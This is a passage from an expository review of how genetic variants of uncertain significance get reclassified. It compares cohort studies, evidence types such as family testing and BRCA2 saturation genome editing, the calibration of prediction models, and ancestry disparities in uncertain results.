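The large cohorts differ on whether upgrades or downgrades come sooner. At Invitae, uncertain variants took a mean of 22.4 months (SD 18.9) to be reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 30.7 months (SD 20.0) to be reclassified as benign or likely benign. At Myriad, the median time to an amended report was 22 months for an upgrade and 14 months for a downgrade. Times at Invitae varied widely, and a few very slow cases raise a mean much more than a median. There is no good reason to tell patients that upgrades come faster or slower than downgrades.

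*The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* followed patients at two sites in Southern California from 1996 to early 2017. Laboratories changed the classification of 315 of the 1,816 variants (17.3%), and changed 51 of those 315 more than once. Changes were more common for patients from minorities, and 90.3% of the distinct changes were downgrades. The median time to a change was 3.55 years, with a range of 63 days to 20.2 years. These times leave out variants that had not changed yet, so a longer study will find longer times.

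Limited follow-up can also make reclassification seem to be speeding up. In *Reclassification of Variants Following Renal Genetics Testing*, Lim, Borden and colleagues (2024) studied 425 patients who had genetic tests at a kidney clinic in Cleveland between January 2019 and June 2023. The median time to an amendment fell from 27.1 months for reports from 2019 to 5.3 months for reports from 2022. Lim and colleagues suggest that active research is speeding up the understanding of uncertain variants. That may be true, but the times would have fallen even if nothing in the field had improved, because the study closed in June 2023 and no report from 2022 could have taken longer than 18 months to change.

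A better measure is the share of classifications of a given age that no longer hold, which requires reviewing all of them at once. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* (Fernandez-Falgueras, Coll and colleagues, 2024) describes such a review at a hospital in Girona, Spain. Starting in January 2022, the team reassessed all 1,425 variants that the hospital had reported between 2012 and 2021 in 618 patients with inherited heart disease or a sudden cardiac death, using the 2015 guidelines and the refinements published since. Of the variants reported in 2021, 4.6% changed class, compared with 35% of those from 2018 and more than 40% of those from 2017 and earlier.

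The age of the reports is not the only reason this curve rises steeply. The oldest reports date from before the 2015 guidelines, when the hospital used its own rules, and large databases of healthy people's DNA appeared in the same decade. Reassessing a variant reported in 2013 therefore meant applying new rules and new population data as well as nine more years of case reports. The curve is probably flatter for results issued today, unless the rules change again.

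### What the subclasses predict

An average over the whole uncertain class hides differences within it. Data from the four laboratories that split the class into subclasses can show whether a variant's position within it predicts its later classification. Bennett and colleagues pooled 151,368 variants: 44,113 from the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine at Mass General Brigham in Boston, 40,828 from Baylor Genetics, 38,016 from Quest Diagnostics and 28,411 from Labcorp. They compared each variant's first class in the study period with its latest one. The periods differed by laboratory but all fell between 2016 and early 2024. None of the laboratories changed its rules much in that time, so the reclassifications came mainly from new evidence, unlike many of those in Girona.

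When a variant's classification changed, it was 4.3 times as likely to move towards benign as towards pathogenic. The ratio was nine to one for variants that started as VUS-low, six to one for VUS-mid, and only 1.4 to one for VUS-high. VUS-high was the least stable group, with 519 variants (10.2%) changing, although it held 4.0% of all the variants in the study.

The ratio of 1.4 downward moves to each upward move includes moves from VUS-high to lower subclasses of VUS, such as VUS-mid. On these figures, about 215 VUS-high variants moved up, all to likely pathogenic or pathogenic, the only categories above VUS-high. About 300 moved down, but only two reached likely benign and none reached benign. Almost all the VUS-high variants that left the uncertain class therefore became likely pathogenic or pathogenic. A patient whose report says only "uncertain" would not have seen the downward moves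 within that class.

No VUS-low variant became pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but five moved up as far as VUS-high. Two others became risk alleles, variants that slightly raise the odds of a common disease without causing a rare one. One of these, which the laboratory had doubted was a cause of a rare single-gene form of diabetes, later became a likely risk allele for type 2 diabetes.

The 10.2% and the zero may partly reflect how often laboratories rechecked each subclass. The laboratories had created the subclasses partly to decide which variants to investigate first, so they probably rechecked VUS-high variants more often than the rest and VUS-low variants less often. A laboratory can't upgrade a variant that it never reopens. Still, subclasses that separate future upgrades this cleanly are a much better guide for a patient than the word "uncertain" alone.

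### Most variants get only one look

In the same four laboratories, 96.7% of variants did not change class. This is little evidence of how reliable the classes are, because Bennett and colleagues counted a variant as unchanged if the laboratory had evaluated it only once in the study period, as was the case for most variants. They could check this at Labcorp and Quest, which had logged every evaluation. Among variants evaluated at least twice, 12.3% changed class at Labcorp and 25.2% at Quest.

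In the Ontario study, the laboratory had re-evaluated 1,912 of its 8,075 variants (23.7%), and 578 of those (30%) changed class. Nobody knows whether the classifications of the other three-quarters would still hold.

A reclassification appears in ClinVar only if the laboratory also updates its entry. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, by Steven Harrison and Heidi Rehm, tracked ClinVar classifications dated January 2016 or later. By July 2019, submitters had changed only 0.95% of the 272,581 uncertain classifications. A January 2023 estimate for the whole archive was 6%. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions*, which quotes that estimate, compared ClinVar with Simons Searchlight, a registry for people with rare genetic neurodevelopmental conditions. For three of the four genes examined, the registry had reclassified uncertain variants significantly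 more often than ClinVar's submitters.

The table arranges these rates from lowest to highest.

| Source | Denominator | Share that changed class |
|---|---|---|
| *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* | 272,581 uncertain classifications in ClinVar, over at most three and a half years | 0.95% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 151,368 variants of all classes at four laboratories | 3.3% |
| Hahn and colleagues | 8,075 variants of all classes in Ontario | 7.2% |
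| Chen and colleagues | 512,983 uncertain variants at Invitae | 7.3% |
| Myriad cohort | 26,670 uncertain variants | 7.7% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Variants that Labcorp evaluated at least twice | 12.3% |
| Myriad cohort | 184,327 uncertain results in patients' reports | 24.9% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Variants that Quest evaluated at least twice | 25.2% |
| Hahn and colleagues | 1,912 variants that the Ontario laboratory re-evaluated | 30.2% |
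| Fernandez-Falgueras and colleagues | All 1,425 variants, none of them benign, that the Girona hospital had reported | 36.2% |

Re-evaluating every variant would probably change fewer than 30% of classifications, because laboratories mostly reopen a variant when prompted by another patient, a clinician's question or a new paper. The variants they have left alone tend to have less new evidence, and many would keep their current classification. But a full re-evaluation must change more than 7%, because some of these variants surely have relevant evidence in files held elsewhere.

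Only the Girona study avoids the selection problem, and its 36.2% comes from one hospital and one group of diseases, over a decade in which the rules changed. A smaller study of heart rhythm disorders, *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders*, found a similar rate, reclassifying 32% of 53 uncertain variants. Most of the reclassified variants were downgraded, and three became likely pathogenic.

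### Where upgrades outnumber downgrades

In the Cleveland kidney clinic, more uncertain variants moved up than down, the reverse of the usual pattern. More than half of the patients (220 of 425) had at least one uncertain variant in their first report. Over four and a half years, laboratories amended the reports of 20 patients from 19 families, covering 19 variants. Of the 15 that had been uncertain, 10 moved up and 5 moved down.

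Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to how they collected their data. They counted the amended reports that the clinic received from ten laboratories. Five of those laboratories issued no amendments, and some issued them only when a change affected a diagnosis, which in practice meant upgrades. If such a laboratory moved a variant to likely benign, the clinic would not have learned of it. The Myriad and Invitae studies used the companies' own records, which include every change.

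*Comparison of The Results of Sponsored Genetic Testing Panels for Inherited Retinal Diseases* reports results that fit this explanation. One group of roughly a hundred patients had panels from Invitae, and a similar group had panels from another company. Invitae issued 59 amendments covering 71 changes, two-thirds of which moved an uncertain variant to benign. The other company issued three amendments covering four changes. Three moved an uncertain variant to pathogenic, and the fourth moved a likely pathogenic variant to pathogenic. Four changes are far too few to prove a policy, but they would have given a patient at the second company good reason to think that uncertain variants are only ever reclassified as pathogenic.

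Some of the upward lean comes from which variants clinics choose to follow up, not just from reporting habits. The Cleveland clinic stays in touch with patients who have an uncertain variant and probably have a genetic disease, and it arranges tests for their relatives. In *Prevalence and Genetic Spectrum of Inherited Kidney Diseases*, a study of a cohort in China, doctors investigated 52 patients with uncertain variants by examining their symptoms in depth, searching the literature again, testing relatives and consulting genetics experts. Half of the 52 ended up with a positive diagnosis. These patients had kidney disease and a variant in a plausible gene, so they were more likely from the start to have a harmful variant than a woman who takes a 47-gene cancer panel.

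*Reclassifying variations of unknown significance in diseases affecting Saudi Arabia's population reveal new associations*, a study from a hospital in Riyadh, is harder to trust. The investigators upgraded 65 of 194 uncertain variants and downgraded 39, but they relied on prediction software, which is weak evidence, to link the variants to the patients' symptoms. Most of the variants they reclassified had never appeared in any other database.

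Among the Girona hospital's variants, the direction of change also depended on the gene. Overall, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by eight to one, but upgrades were sometimes more common in genes with a definite link to the patient's own disease. Among 143 variants in such genes in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, 16.8% were upgraded and 14.0% were downgraded. Among 18 in patients with long QT syndrome, a disorder of the heart's electrical timing, seven were upgraded and two were downgraded. In dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart stretches and weakens, downgrades were more common even in well-established genes, with 27.3% of variants downgraded and 6.1% upgraded.

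In genes without a definite link to the patient's disease, almost no variant kept a classification of pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Large panels include many such genes, which is one reason most reclassifications in the large cohorts are downgrades. A laboratory that tests fewer, better-understood genes in patients with clear symptoms would expect fewer harmless variants and more upgrades.

Upgrades are a small share of uncertain variants everywhere, but they can change a patient's diagnosis and treatment. In Cleveland, 12 of the 20 patients with an amended report got a new or different diagnosis, and 8 of those 12 had a significant change in treatment. One patient could avoid steroids and other drugs that suppress the immune system, one began enzyme replacement, and one got a brain scan that an insurer had previously refused. By contrast, *Observed frequency and challenges of variant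 reclassification in a hereditary cancer clinic* (2018) found that 40 of 1,103 initial reports were updated, and only three of those updates could have altered medical care. Twenty-nine of the 40 moved a variant from uncertain to likely benign, and clinicians should not have been acting on those variants anyway.

### Do the confident labels hold?

Doctors act on pathogenic and likely pathogenic labels, sometimes with surgery, so a wrong label does more damage than an uncertain one. Of the 9,112 distinct variants that Myriad first classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, only 61 (0.7%) moved to a different clinical category. Of the 8,995 first classified as benign or likely benign, 15 (0.2%) did.

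A classification may stay the same because it is correct or because nobody has rechecked it. Harrison and Rehm tried to assess correctness by asking whether variants labelled likely pathogenic have the 90% chance of being pathogenic that the label implies. ClinVar held 36,808 such classifications from after the start of 2016, and submitters had changed 796 of them (2.2%) by July 2019. Of those 796, 625 became pathogenic, 165 were downgraded to uncertain significance, and 6 became benign or likely benign.

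The share of reclassified likely pathogenic variants that end up pathogenic depends on how one counts the 165 that became uncertain. If one leaves them out and counts only variants that reached pathogenic or benign, 625 of 627 (99.7%) became pathogenic. Including the four that became likely benign gives 625 of 631 (99.1%). For a third estimate, Harrison and Rehm assumed that the 165 would eventually be reclassified like other uncertain variants, with 25.4% moving up and the rest down. In that case, 667 of 796 (83.8%) would end on the pathogenic side. They reasonably regard this as the worst case, since a variant that was once likely pathogenic should have a better chance of moving back up than an ordinary uncertain one.

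The estimates also vary with the kind of variant. When submitters changed a likely pathogenic classification, they upgraded it to pathogenic 88.7% of the time for variants of a type that normally destroys the gene's product, and 71.1% of the time for missense variants. The figure was 89.9% in cancer genes and 75.2% in heart genes, a gap that Harrison and Rehm attribute to the kinds of variant that cause disease in each.

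These percentages describe only the 2.2% of classifications that changed. As Harrison and Rehm acknowledge, the other 36,012 could be right more or less often.

Invitae has since reported a higher figure from a larger set of variants. A conference programme from Invitae (2024) lists a talk on more than 2 million classified variants in more than 3.6 million people. In The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, Invitae scientist Yuya Kobayashi reports that the company traced more than 2 million variants over eight years. He says new data confirmed likely pathogenic and likely benign classifications 99.9% of the time, and about 0.06% of all reclassifications reversed the original class, for example from benign to pathogenic. Nine in ten uncertain variants remained uncertain.

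Kobayashi concludes that if "likely" is supposed to mean 90% and turns out to mean 99.9%, the laboratory must be labelling many variants uncertain that have already passed 90%. This would be the opposite of the usual worry, that labels are overconfident. It agrees with the pilot of SVC v4.0, in which many curators refused to call a variant likely benign at 5% odds of harm.

The 99.9% figure measures only the agreement between Invitae's earlier and later classifications. The company re-evaluated the variants with the same system, Sherloc, starting from the evidence behind the earlier classifications. A published case that was wrong in 2016 may therefore still count as evidence in 2022. New data sometimes expose such errors, but the laboratory has to look for them. An independent check would need evidence that was not used in the first classification, and for most variants no such evidence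 exists yet.

Two further studies are less reassuring. In *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes five years after the initial report*, researchers reassessed variants in people whose protein-coding DNA they had sequenced five years earlier. Of 37 variants first called pathogenic, 35 were still pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Of 20 first called likely pathogenic, six had become pathogenic, five were unchanged, and eight had fallen to uncertain. They could no longer classify the remaining one because its gene's link to the disease was in doubt. The sample is small, but only 11 of the 20 were still at least likely pathogenic, well below 90%.

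*ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* followed 4,917 variants in genes for inherited metabolic disorders that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic between 2014 and 2020. By the end of 2020, 34% had a different entry, a figure that includes changes in ClinVar's review stars, which show how much review a classification has had. Most changes were towards stronger support, but support weakened for 8% of the 4,917 variants, most often because ClinVar now marked their classifications as conflicting.

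Girona had the worst record. Of the 289 variants its hospital had reported as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 128 (44.3%) were still in one of those two classes after reassessment, while 113 (39.1%) had dropped to uncertain and 48 (16.6%) to likely benign or benign. Pathogenic classifications were much more stable than likely pathogenic ones. Of the 63 pathogenic variants, 48 kept their exact class, compared with 49 of the 226 likely pathogenic variants, another 26 of which moved up to pathogenic. The hospital had also been inconsistent from patient to patient, giving at least two different classes to 45 of the 129 variants it had found more than once.

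Confident labels were right 99.9% of the time at Invitae but 44% of the time in the Girona study, partly because the two studies counted different things. Invitae counted only confirmations and reversals when new data arrived, while the Girona researchers reassessed everything and counted a fall to uncertain as a failure. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Harrison and Rehm's method counts only the likely pathogenic variants that became pathogenic or ended on the benign side. By that method, 26 of Girona's variants went up and 46 went down, so 36% would count as confirmed.

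The date of the original classification explains most of the rest. All 48 variants that ended on the benign side had received their confident label before the 2015 guidelines. Fernandez-Falgueras and colleagues say that the older methods had overestimated how many variants cause disease, and that population databases then showed many of them to be too common to do so. None of the variants the hospital confidently labelled after 2015 turned out benign. Some were downgraded to uncertain, which is still a serious change for the family because relatives can no longer use the variant to find out who needs heart check-ups.

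Confident classifications made under the current rules sometimes turn out to be wrong. Bennett and colleagues found three variants that moved from likely pathogenic to likely benign. Two changed after a ClinGen expert panel reassessed the functional data. The third lay close to the disease-causing variant on the same stretch of DNA, so patients tended to inherit both, and the evidence that it was harmful no longer held once researchers identified the other variant.

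SVC v4.0 will change the rules again. Bennett and colleagues expect that many of their VUS-low variants will become likely benign under it, and that some VUS-mid variants will become VUS-low. Laboratories will then issue many downgrades without any new evidence about the variants. Anyone who measures reclassification across that date will have to separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of new evidence, which the Girona study could only partly do for the 2015 rule change.

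## What evidence resolves an uncertain variant?

A variant can move to another class only if the rules change or new evidence appears. That evidence can come from the patient's relatives, databases of other people's DNA, the patient's RNA or experiments on cells. In most genes it accumulates slowly, one family or one published case at a time. Part of BRCA2 is now an exception because two research groups have tested almost every possible single-letter change there in living cells. Prediction software covers every gene, but its results depend heavily on the variants used to train it. In 2026 one such model classified nearly half of 40,894 uncertain variants as pathogenic, far more than the other evidence supports.

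### Testing the family

A child has only one or two de novo changes in its protein-making DNA, meaning changes that neither parent has. If a child with a severe disorder has such a change in a gene known to cause that disorder, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The change counts for 4 points if tests confirm that the parents are the biological parents.

*Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* describes Simons Searchlight, a registry whose genetic counsellors review each uncertain variant every year. Of 351 uncertain variants in single genes, they upgraded 89 to pathogenic or likely pathogenic and downgraded 15. The table gives their reasons for the upgrades.

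| Reason for the upgrade | Variants |
|---|---|
| The variant is de novo, with both parents confirmed | 29 (32.6%) |
| Researchers had since linked the gene to a disease | 18 (20.2%) |
| Several unrelated people in the registry have the variant | 16 (18.0%) |
| Further criteria from the 2015 guidelines applied | 7 (7.9%) |
| Other cases appeared in the literature or ClinVar | 6 (6.7%) |
| A published experiment showed damage | 3 (3.4%) |
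| The variant lies in a known hotspot for harmful changes | 3 (3.4%) |
| Newer software predicted damage | 3 (3.4%) |
| RNA sequencing showed damage | 2 (2.2%) |

The listed reasons add up to 87, so two upgrades have no stated reason. In 27 of the 29 de novo cases, the patient's own clinic had already tested the parents, and the registry only had to put the results together. Inheritance was unknown for 61.9% of the variants that stayed uncertain. The registry offers parents free tests, but some decline. They may think the uncertain result is already a diagnosis, or fear learning that they passed the variant on. Others live where posting a sample is difficult.

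De novo evidence would not help Joan, whose family history suggests an inherited risk. For a disease that runs in families, a laboratory checks whether affected relatives share the variant. Each child or sibling of a carrier has a one-in-two chance of having it, whether or not it causes disease. If three affected relatives, each one step further from the patient in the family tree, all have the variant, the probability of that happening by chance is one in eight. This multiplies the odds that the variant causes the disease by 8, which adds nearly 3 points.

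Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2*, describe a missense variant that the Samsung Medical Center in Seoul found in six patients. Three were relatives with breast cancer, which counted as moderate evidence and, together with experiments, was enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic. Family evidence is weaker for breast cancer than for a rare disease, because breast cancer is common and penetrance is incomplete. It also cannot distinguish a variant's effect from the effects of nearby variants on the same stretch of DNA.

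### How common can a harmful variant be?

The frequency of a rare disease limits how common a variant that causes it can be. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and half the carriers of a harmful variant develop it. Even if a single variant caused every case, only 1 person in 5,000 could have it. If a database shows the variant in 1 person in 500, the laboratory can rule it out as the cause. For diseases caused by one faulty copy of a gene, laboratories usually exclude variants with a frequency above 0.1%, according to *Genetic analysis of neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review.

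This reasoning works best for diseases that start early, because a database of adults may include people who have a harmful variant but won't fall ill until 70. *Whole-genome sequencing of 1,171 elderly admixed individuals from Brazil* (2022) therefore collected DNA from older people, who make a better comparison group for diseases of later life.

### Reading the RNA

Some variants disrupt splicing, so a piece of the gene's message goes missing or an unwanted piece stays in. A laboratory can check for this by sequencing RNA, which carries the message, from the patient's blood. One of the Seoul variants changes the last letter of a coding segment in BRCA2. Software predicted that the cell would skip the whole segment, and an earlier experiment had shown abnormal splicing from a different change at the same position. This evidence moved the variant towards likely pathogenic.

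RNA tests provide direct evidence, but only for some variants. They cannot detect the effect of a missense variant that damages the protein without changing splicing. The gene must also be active in a tissue the laboratory can sample, and many genes that matter in the brain or heart are barely expressed in blood.

### Testing every variant in a gene region

Researchers used to test variants one at a time, usually after a laboratory had found them in patients. Multiplexed assays test thousands in one experiment, including variants not yet seen in patients. In one version, saturation genome editing, researchers write every possible single-letter change into a gene inside living cells.

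In *Functional evaluation and clinical classification of BRCA2 variants*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 6,959 of the 6,960 possible single-letter changes in the part of BRCA2 that encodes the protein's DNA-binding region, where most known pathogenic missense variants lie. They used human cells that have a single copy of each chromosome, and so no spare BRCA2, and that die without a working copy. They inserted the changes into the cells' own BRCA2 gene with CRISPR-Cas9 editing and sequenced the cells' DNA over 14 days. Cells with a harmless change multiplied while cells with a damaging change died out, so the fall in a variant's share of the DNA measured the damage.

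To calibrate these scores, the researchers used nonsense variants as examples of a broken gene and silent variants, which leave the protein's sequence unchanged, as examples of a working one. A statistical model then gave each variant a probability of being pathogenic. Of 4,583 missense variants, 84.6% fell on the benign side, 13.3% fell on the pathogenic side, and the rest stayed uncertain. The assay agreed with ClinVar on 94% of the known pathogenic missense variants and 95% of the benign ones, although that comparison included only 70 variants. It also detected damage from 13 silent variants and 69 variants just outside the coding segments, probably because they disrupt splicing. An assay that gives cells an already spliced copy of the gene would miss this damage.

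Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Saturation genome editing-based clinical classification of BRCA2 variants*, tested variants in the same region using mouse stem cells that carry the human gene. ClinVar listed 1,282 of these variants as missense VUS, and the assay scored 77.2% of those as benign and 20.4% as pathogenic.

### When two good assays disagree

The two studies disagreed on 1,041 of the 6,383 variants that both had tested (16.3%). ClinGen's rules for BRCA2 assign no functional evidence to variants with conflicting results. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to 88 variants from 526 patients in Seoul, and 13 of those variants had conflicting results. Each assay was clearly wrong at least once. The mouse-cell assay scored a nonsense variant found in nine patients as benign, and the human-cell assay did the same for a variant that destroys a splice site. The human-cell assay made two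 serious errors and the mouse-cell assay made three, but 13 variants are too few to rank the assays.

Hu, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Combining multiplexed assays of variant effect for enhanced BRCA2 variant classification*, merged the raw data from both experiments instead of discarding conflicting results. Using the combined scores and the other evidence that ClinGen's rules allow, they could classify 92.8% of the 6,383 variants. Among 4,438 missense variants, they classified 3,769 as benign or likely benign and 237 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Without the assay data, they could classify only 126.

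On 158 missense variants of known class, the combined model made one error, compared with three for each original study. It may do slightly worse on new variants, because Hu and colleagues chose it from several models for performing best on these 158.

A better check is whether people with the variant get cancer, because an assay measures only whether cells survive. Hu and colleagues compared 376,778 women with breast cancer, all tested by a testing company, with 194,610 women without cancer. Missense variants with strong evidence of damage were associated with 5.5 times the odds of breast cancer. The figure was 3.4 in studies that drew their patients from the general population. That is probably a fairer estimate, since women who get genetic tests tend to have a family history. *Reclassification of BRCA2 Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Saturation Genome Editing* (2026) looked at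 88 uncertain variants from 15,092 patients with breast cancer. The 15 damaging variants were associated with more breast and ovarian cancer in the family and more cancers in the second breast.

### Why a normal result settles more than a damaging one

In Seoul, the two assays agreed on 29 variants that had been uncertain. The new evidence moved 24 of them to likely benign and 3 to likely pathogenic. One variant became likely benign on its normal assay results alone. The remaining two had damaging results in both assays but stayed uncertain, because each had 4 points from the experiments and 1 from elsewhere, one short of likely pathogenic. Hu and colleagues found that 242 of the 964 variants with strong evidence of damage also had too little evidence overall to be classified as likely pathogenic.

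Most uncertain variants in this region are probably harmless, so any fair rule would downgrade most of them. The low evidence threshold for likely benign only speeds this up, while reclassifying a damaging variant may have to wait for evidence from a second family or another patient.

The weight a laboratory gives an assay matters as much as the assay itself. In *Scalable approaches for generating, validating and incorporating data from high-throughput functional assays*, Padigepati, Stafford and colleagues (2024) describe how Invitae added assay data to its classification system. They assessed experiments on 66 genes, 44 from their own work and 22 published by others. For each gene, they trained a model to separate known pathogenic from known benign variants. They kept the 24 models that did this well, including only 5 of the 22 built on published data. Most of the others had too few known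 variants for a proper check or could not tell the two groups apart.

Invitae then re-evaluated 3,474 uncertain variants for which these models offered usable evidence. It reclassified 436 (12.6%), downgrading 309 and upgrading 127. This is far below the 93% in Seoul, mostly because Invitae gives assay results less weight. In its system an assay usually earns at most 2 points, while likely benign needs 3 and likely pathogenic needs 4. Under ClinGen's BRCA2 rules, a clearly normal result earns −4, and −2 is enough for likely benign.

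Invitae's caution is reasonable for a new model built on a few dozen known variants, but less so for an assay with the track record of the BRCA2 studies. Most genes have no such assay yet. *Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS* (Woo, Casadei and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98% of missense variants in BARD1, another breast cancer gene, are still uncertain. In its assay, 13% of missense variants destroyed the gene's function, almost the same share as in the BRCA2 region.

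### Calibrating a prediction

Prediction programs estimate whether a variant does damage, using features such as how much the amino acid at that position varies between species and how different the new amino acid is from the old. Because the score is not a probability, a laboratory can count it as evidence only after someone has found out how often variants with that score turn out to be pathogenic.

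Suppose researchers collect 100 pathogenic and 900 benign variants, a ratio of 1 to 9. Of these, 20 pathogenic and 18 benign variants score between 0.80 and 0.85. The ratio in that band is about 1.1 to 1, ten times the ratio in the whole set, so a score there multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 10. That is more than the 4.3 required for moderate evidence but less than the 18.7 required for strong evidence, so a score in that band counts for 2 points. Researchers repeat this for each band to build a table that converts scores into points.

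The method fails if the variants in the collection are not independent of the program. Many programs were trained on ClinVar, so a test on ClinVar variants may include some from their training data. Even with those removed, a program may appear accurate because laboratories use prediction scores when they classify variants, and its own score, or a similar program's, helped to set the label. A program can also do well by learning which genes have many pathogenic entries, which is little help in judging a new variant in one of those genes.

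The BRCA2 experiments allow a comparison that avoids this circularity. Huang and colleagues measured how reliably each method ranks a pathogenic variant above a benign one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On 70 missense variants from ClinVar, their assay and the programs AlphaMissense and BayesDel all scored above 0.96. On variants measured in a separate laboratory test of DNA repair, the assay scored 0.98, AlphaMissense 0.93 and BayesDel 0.86. ClinGen's BRCA panel uses BayesDel when it classifies variants, which may partly explain why BayesDel scored higher on the ClinVar variants.

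Even a good program wrongly flags many variants when most are harmless. AlphaMissense flagged 74% of the missense variants that the assay found damaging and cleared 84% of those that worked normally. At these rates, it would correctly flag about 450 of the region's 611 damaging variants and wrongly flag about 620 of its 3,879 normal ones.

Computational predictions can also influence assay results. Huang and colleagues needed a prior probability for their statistical model and chose 20% because AlphaMissense predicted that 22.7% of missense variants in the region were likely pathogenic. This choice probably had little effect on most variants, since their survival scores were usually clearly high or clearly low. But it means the assay results and AlphaMissense's predictions are not fully independent evidence.

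### A model that called 47% of uncertain variants pathogenic

Nizamuddin, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance*, trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The training data were drawn from a set of 63,753 ClinVar variants that laboratories had classified with confidence, mostly as pathogenic or benign in cancer genes. The model used nine features, chiefly a general damage score called CADD, the type of variant and its frequency. On variants held back from training, it ranked a pathogenic variant above a benign one 99.95% of the time.

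The researchers then ran it on 40,894 uncertain variants. It rated 47.4% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 21.9% as benign or likely benign, and left 30.7% uncertain. In the large cohorts, laboratories downgraded about 80% to 90% of the uncertain variants they reclassified. The paper's significance statement gives different results, a ranking score of 0.961 and 36.9% of variants reclassified, which may be left over from an earlier version.

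Nizamuddin and colleagues attribute the high share to the patients. People who take a cancer panel often have cancer or a family history of it, so their uncertain variants should include more harmful ones than a random sample would. The historical record also covers only the 7% or so of variants that changed class, so many harmful ones could in principle still be among the other 93%.

The experiments make this explanation unlikely. They measured variants whether or not anyone had resolved them, and the higher of the two BRCA2 estimates for missense VUS in ClinVar was 20.4%. That figure already reflects the selection of patients, because laboratories had found and reported these variants. BRCA2 could differ from the average cancer gene, but nothing suggests that it has less than half the usual share of harmful variants.

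A more likely cause is the training data. Of the pathogenic variants, 83.7% were types that usually destroy the protein, such as nonsense variants, and 77.3% of the benign ones were types with little effect, mostly silent changes. Laboratories classify many of these variants by rule, largely from the same features the model used, so the model could reach near-perfect accuracy by learning those rules. But 86.6% of the uncertain variants were in the middle category, which is mostly missense, and the model had much less training on that category.

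The starting probability makes this worse. The researchers weighted the pathogenic and benign classes equally in training, which amounts to a prior of 50%. If a score of 0.8, their threshold for pathogenic, meant an 80% probability in a balanced set, the evidence would multiply the odds by 4. With the usual 10% prior, the probability would then be 31%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 still left 27.4% of the uncertain variants on the pathogenic side, and by the same arithmetic their probability would be about 68%. Both groups would stay uncertain on the points scale.

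Another test gives the model some support. ENIGMA, the international consortium that classifies BRCA variants, had classified 671 variants that ClinVar listed as uncertain, 506 as benign and 165 as pathogenic. The model's classifications matched ENIGMA's for 601 of them (89.6%), and it classified only 9 of the benign variants as pathogenic. It classified 168 of the 671 (25%) as pathogenic, about half its rate for the whole collection. The paper does not report how many of the 671 were missense, so the agreement may come mostly from types of variant that are easy to classify. Agreement was 98.8% in a second test, on 7,446 BRCA variants, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because expert panels post their classifications in ClinVar and the training data included ClinVar variants that expert panels had reviewed.

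Anyone with the model could measure how much it overcalls by running it on missense variants in the BRCA2 region that were not in its training set and comparing the results with the assays. If it classified about 15% to 20% of them as pathogenic, mostly correctly, the 47% would have to come from other genes. If it classified close to half as pathogenic, it would be overcalling.

Patients' family histories offer another test. If the 19,393 variants are mostly harmful, their carriers should have about as much cancer in the family as carriers of known pathogenic variants in the same genes. Researchers can compare whole groups this way, as Hu and colleagues did, without first resolving any individual variant. They could also publish the predictions now and check them against later reclassifications. At Invitae's past rate, about 1,400 of the 19,393 would change class within eight years.

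A rough count makes 47% hard to believe. *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations* (Dawood, Fayer and colleagues, 2024) found that people in large DNA databases have on average 24 to 30 variants that ClinVar lists as uncertain, and about 4 that it lists as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. If 47% of the uncertain ones were harmful, a typical person would have 11 to 14 additional harmful variants. This estimate overstates the problem, because variants that many people share make up most of a per-person count and are the most likely to be benign.

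Nizamuddin and colleagues say their predictions should help laboratories choose which variants to investigate and should not replace a clinical classification. The model may be useful for that purpose if it ranks missense variants well. A clinician who assumed that "likely pathogenic" in its output meant the same as in the 2015 guidelines could recommend surgery to a patient whose variant is harmless.

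### Language models

Much of the evidence for classifying a variant is in published case reports. A curator has to find each patient, check that two papers do not describe the same family and decide which criteria apply. A language model can read the papers and propose criteria, and the hearing-loss system OtoVCE also proposes a class. A model's training data may include the variant's ClinVar entry or the paper that announced its class, so agreement with ClinVar is poor evidence that the model worked out the class from the case reports. A fair test would use variants first classified after the model's training data ended, and would check each criterion against the cited paper. Errors in single criteria matter because one misread case report can add enough points to change a variant's class, even if most of the final labels in the test match.

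### Why some patients receive more uncertain results

Gaps in the databases can lead to wrong diagnoses as well as uncertain ones. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (2016), Manrai, Funke and colleagues examined variants that laboratories had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Several were too common in the general population to cause it, and these were much more common in Black Americans than in white Americans. Laboratories had reported such variants as pathogenic to patients of African or unspecified ancestry, then later reclassified the variants as benign. Relatives who lacked the variant might have given up heart check-ups they still needed. In simulations, including even a small number of Black Americans in the original comparison groups would probably have prevented the mistakes.

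Today a laboratory is more likely to call such a variant uncertain, but uncertain results are also unevenly distributed across ancestry groups. Dawood and colleagues found an average of 29.8 uncertain variants per person among 206,975 people of mainly non-European ancestry, compared with 24.3 among 213,663 people of mainly European ancestry. In the Simons registry, 14.3% of white participants entered with an uncertain variant, compared with 23.3% of participants from other groups.

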